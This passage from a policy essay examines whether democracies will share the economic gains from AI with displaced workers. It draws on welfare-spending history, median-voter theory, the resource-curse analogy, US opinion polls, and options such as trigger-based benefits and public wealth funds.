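| Sweden | 0.7% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 26.3% | 15.8% | 1.7% |
| United States | 0.3% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 1.2% |

The tendency of countries to spend a larger share of GDP on social support as they grow richer is very strong over a century but much less reliable over a few decades. After Britain cut poor relief in the 1830s, its social spending did not return to the same share of GDP until about 1930, when income per person had more than doubled. American social spending rose from 0.6% of GDP in 1930 to 6.2% in 1940, during the Depression, then fell to 5.8% by 1950 even though the economy had grown a great deal. The Cato Institute's *Wealthier countries have larger governments. The question is, why?* also describes periods when national income rose and government's share of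 it fell.

Some countries have become rich without a large welfare state. South Korea and Ireland spend 15% of GDP or less on social programs, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ireland's share looks smaller than it otherwise would because foreign companies' profits inflate its GDP.

Growth was also only one of several changes under way. More people gained the vote, and populations aged. Lindert (1996), in *What Limits Social Spending?*, found that changes in the relative size of age groups had a major effect on social spending between 1960 and 1981. Taxes also became easier to collect because employers could deduct them from pay. If easier collection helped welfare states grow, a boom that moves income from pay to capital may not have the same effect.

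The last column is the most relevant to displaced workers. In 2010 nearly a tenth of the American workforce was unemployed, yet the country spent only 1.2% of GDP on unemployment benefits and job programmes. This somewhat understates the support they received, since some laid-off workers claim disability benefits or retire early. Even so, a country can have a large welfare state and do little for someone who loses her job at 40.

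If AI displaces many people, spending the same share of a larger GDP may not be enough. Suppose a country spends 1% of GDP on its unemployed, the economy grows by 35% and unemployment triples. If the share stays at 1%, each unemployed person gets 55% less than before.

### Does prosperity make voters more generous?

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman made the best-known case that growth makes people more generous. Like Easterlin, he thought that people compare themselves both with their own past and with others. He argued that when most people are living better than they used to, they worry less about others catching up with them, and so become more tolerant and more willing to help the poor. When living standards stagnate, he argued, people guard what they have. Altman similarly warned that democracies become antagonistic without growth.

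Some American history fits the idea that growth makes people more generous. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, after several years of fast growth. But it created Social Security and national unemployment insurance in 1935, when the economy was still deep in the Depression, and Friedman accepted that the New Deal was an exception. A slump can also make people generous, perhaps because more people need help or fear they soon will.

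The past half-century is harder to judge. Dynan and colleagues note that the median American's income, after inflation, has risen by more than 50% in that time, yet the public still shows little support for raising taxes. Friedman's defenders could reply that 50% over fifty years is only about 0.8% a year, too slow for most people to feel they are getting ahead.

That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for relying on AI growth. Friedman's argument requires most people to be better off than before. If AI's gains go mainly to the richest fifth, as in three of the four scenarios by Dynan and colleagues, his theory gives no reason to expect more generosity from everyone else.

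### Do voters redistribute when the rich pull ahead?

In 1981, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard proposed a more self-interested reason for sharing. In their model, the government taxes everybody at the same rate and pays everybody the same amount, which means anyone with a below-average income can gain. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so most voters are in this position.

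Suppose the median voter earns $60,000 and the average income is $90,000. A 10% tax costs her $6,000 and pays her $9,000. She would not want a 100% tax, though, because higher taxes discourage work and leave less to share. If each ten points of tax reduced average income by 5%, and her own earnings stayed the same, the best rate for her would be

1 − (median income ÷ average income)

which is 33%. If AI raised the average to $120,000 and left her on $60,000, her preferred rate would rise to 50%. But if AI doubled everybody's income, it would stay at 33%. In this model, growth leads to a higher tax rate only if it is unequal.

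The evidence is mostly against the model. *Testing Theories of Redistribution* (Huber, Machtei and Stephens, 2023) measured how much taxes and benefits reduced inequality among working-age households, using 504 annual observations of rich countries from 1969 to 2019. The further the average income was above the median, the less governments redistributed. This pattern appeared even though layoffs tend to push the figures the other way, by making incomes before tax more unequal and increasing benefit payments even if no law changes.

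The theory has also done poorly in other tests. *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty* found no support for it in 110 observations, and *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* found little support in American states between 1979 and 1991. *The Median Voter Hypothesis, Income Inequality, and Income Redistribution* found that middle-income groups gained more from redistribution in more unequal countries, but this pattern nearly disappeared when pensions were excluded.

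One likely reason is that the model assumes everybody votes, understands how taxes affect the economy and cares about no other issue. In practice, poorer people vote less often, and many voters choose a party for its views on religion or immigration. Huber and colleagues found that redistribution depends on which parties govern. They argue that strong unions and left-wing parties build generous welfare states, and that high inequality is often a sign that workers are poorly organised. AI could weaken unions further, since a strike achieves little if machines can do the work.

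Voters may also care about who the money helps. Lindert's 1996 study found that countries spent less on every major kind of social programme where middle incomes were further above those of the poor. Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson likewise argue that the middle class sides with whichever group is closer to it in income. Huber and colleagues found that benefits were more generous where the middle was relatively close to the poor, though overall redistribution was no greater. If AI mainly replaces call-centre staff, accountants may see unemployment as somebody else's problem. They would have more reason to support generous benefits if AI were taking their jobs too.

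### What Congress did as America grew richer

Economists disagree about whether rich countries have continued to redistribute more in recent decades. Lindert's *Making Social Spending Work* (2021) finds that all prosperous countries have moved towards helping the poor more over the past century, and that retreats were rare and did not last. *Mitigating the gap between the rich and the poor* also reports a significant increase in redistribution. But Huber and colleagues attribute part of the rise in inequality to stagnant or declining redistribution. They leave out every household with an elderly member, so they don't count most of the growth in pensions.

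In the United States, social spending grew from 7% of GDP in 1960 to 19% in 2010, while federal revenue showed no trend relative to GDP. The government paid for the increase partly by spending a smaller share of GDP on defence and partly by borrowing.

Congress has both reduced and increased inequality as the country has grown richer. Dynan and colleagues list several changes that reduced it, including wider access to Medicaid, subsidies for private health insurance and tax credits for low earners. They contrast these with the large tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the large benefit cuts of 2025. The economy was growing and unemployment was low in both years. Unemployment was also low in 2022, when Congress let the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme lapse, although helping a few laid-off workers would have cost very little.

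This record gives little reason to expect that Congress will automatically share AI's gains. In July 2026, Dynan and colleagues listed wage insurance for displaced workers and a public wealth fund among possible responses to AI, but both were still proposals.

### When governments no longer need workers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove a government's reason to share wealth with its citizens. Governments build schools and safety nets partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, most tax would come from AI companies and other owners of capital, so spending on people would no longer bring in revenue. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

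The idea comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need a productive population to tax. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for instance, has enormous mineral wealth, but the World Bank estimates that nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

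Countries with similar oil income can share it very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Neither country was a democracy. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s.

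Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because an oil industry still needs some workers and will eventually run out of oil. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, so a government might have less to fear from a revolt.

Norway is the usual counter-example. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it put the revenue into a fund for the public. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would already have elections and courts when AI arrives.

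Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. It charges no personal income tax, so it doesn't depend on taxing its workers. But when oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators now set the amount each year. Alaskans' votes have preserved the dividend, but not at the level the original formula would pay.

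The usual reply to Drago and Laine is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes, as pensioners do. But most voters expect to become pensioners, and they may not expect to lose their jobs to AI. Dynan and colleagues also expect owners of capital to gain political power if their share of income rises sharply, and Trammell and Patel have the same concern.

Votes would protect displaced workers most if AI displaced a majority of people. In the most severe scenario by Dynan and colleagues, only 6% of workers lose their jobs, and a group that small depends on the sympathy of everyone else. In the early years, displaced workers may therefore have more to fear from neglect, as the hand-loom weavers did, than from a government that no longer needs workers' taxes. The average OECD government raised only about 12% of its revenue from company taxes in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about three-quarters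 of its revenue from oil. Rich countries would have to become much more like Saudi Arabia in how they raise revenue before their governments could do without taxes on workers.

### What Americans say they want

Americans expect AI to help the economy more than it helps them. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, respondents expected AI to bring growth but not jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Eight in ten respondents to a poll thought the government should prioritise protecting American workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But people had little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

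Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, reported a June poll by the research firm Verasight in which nearly seven in ten respondents supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, as Sanders's bill would. Support was still 64% when the question named Sanders. Diamant nevertheless described public ownership as "far from becoming law".

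For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, an advocacy group that wants to spread AI's gains, gave respondents short arguments for and against 79 policies before asking them to choose a side. Hearing the case against a policy may reduce support for it, but 61 still had more supporters than opponents, and the top dozen led by at least 40 points, or about 70% to 30%. Policies on jobs and training were clearly more popular than income support, taxes or public ownership.

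Other surveys also show a preference for work. In the 2025 survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, more people chose a public job than a UBI, and 67% said a world in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Only 6% thought the government should provide no general help. The preference for training extends beyond the United States. The OECD's *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth* (2025) reports that more than 70% of respondents across 27 countries wanted more public investment in retraining and higher education.

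These answers suit a transition in which new jobs appear. They fit a future with few jobs left less well, because training would then do little good and governments would need the less popular taxes and income support.

### Committing in advance

If nobody can be sure that a future legislature will share the gains from AI with people who lose work, today's legislature could try to commit it to doing so. The main options differ in when they take effect and how easily politicians could undo them.

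| Commitment | When it takes effect | How politicians could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits triggered by unemployment | When the official rate passes a threshold | Repeal the law, even before the first payment |
| Share purchases triggered by the capital share | When owners' share of income passes a threshold | Stop buying, or sell the shares |
| A public wealth fund | As soon as the fund has shares | Cut the payments, as in Alaska |
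| Shares in people's own accounts | As soon as people receive them | Tax the accounts or take private property |

Benefits that expand only after a trigger, such as high unemployment, cost almost nothing if AI causes little harm, which makes them easier to pass. They are also easy to repeal before the trigger is reached, because there are no recipients yet to defend them. For example, if Congress voted in 2027 to expand benefits once unemployment reached 8%, and it had reached 7.5% in 2031, opponents could repeal the law before anyone received a payment.

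Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax. A president and a narrow majority in Congress can change tax rates, but giving up public shares would face larger political and legal obstacles. People may also see dividends as income they have earned rather than welfare. The same feeling protects Social Security and Medicare, whose recipients paid into them through their wages. Franklin Roosevelt defended Social Security's payroll contributions by arguing that they would stop politicians from scrapping the programme.

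Giving people shares directly protects them better from politicians than giving them a claim on a public fund, but less well from bad luck. A laid-off accountant might have to sell her shares to pay the mortgage, and would then have no claim on later growth. The government could prevent such sales by giving people only a claim on the fund, but a later legislature could change the terms of that claim more easily than it could take somebody's shares.

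Congress has passed a small version of the idea. The 2025 tax law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turned 18. Much larger transfers would cost today's owners or taxpayers a great deal, and the job losses they are meant to cover might never happen.

However, Dynan and colleagues warn that if AI's gains go mainly to owners of capital, those owners may be powerful enough to block some policies by the time the evidence is clear. Amodei hopes self-interest will persuade them to support such policies sooner. In a passage Dynan and colleagues quote, he says that billionaires who don't support a good version of progressive taxation will "get a bad version designed by a mob".
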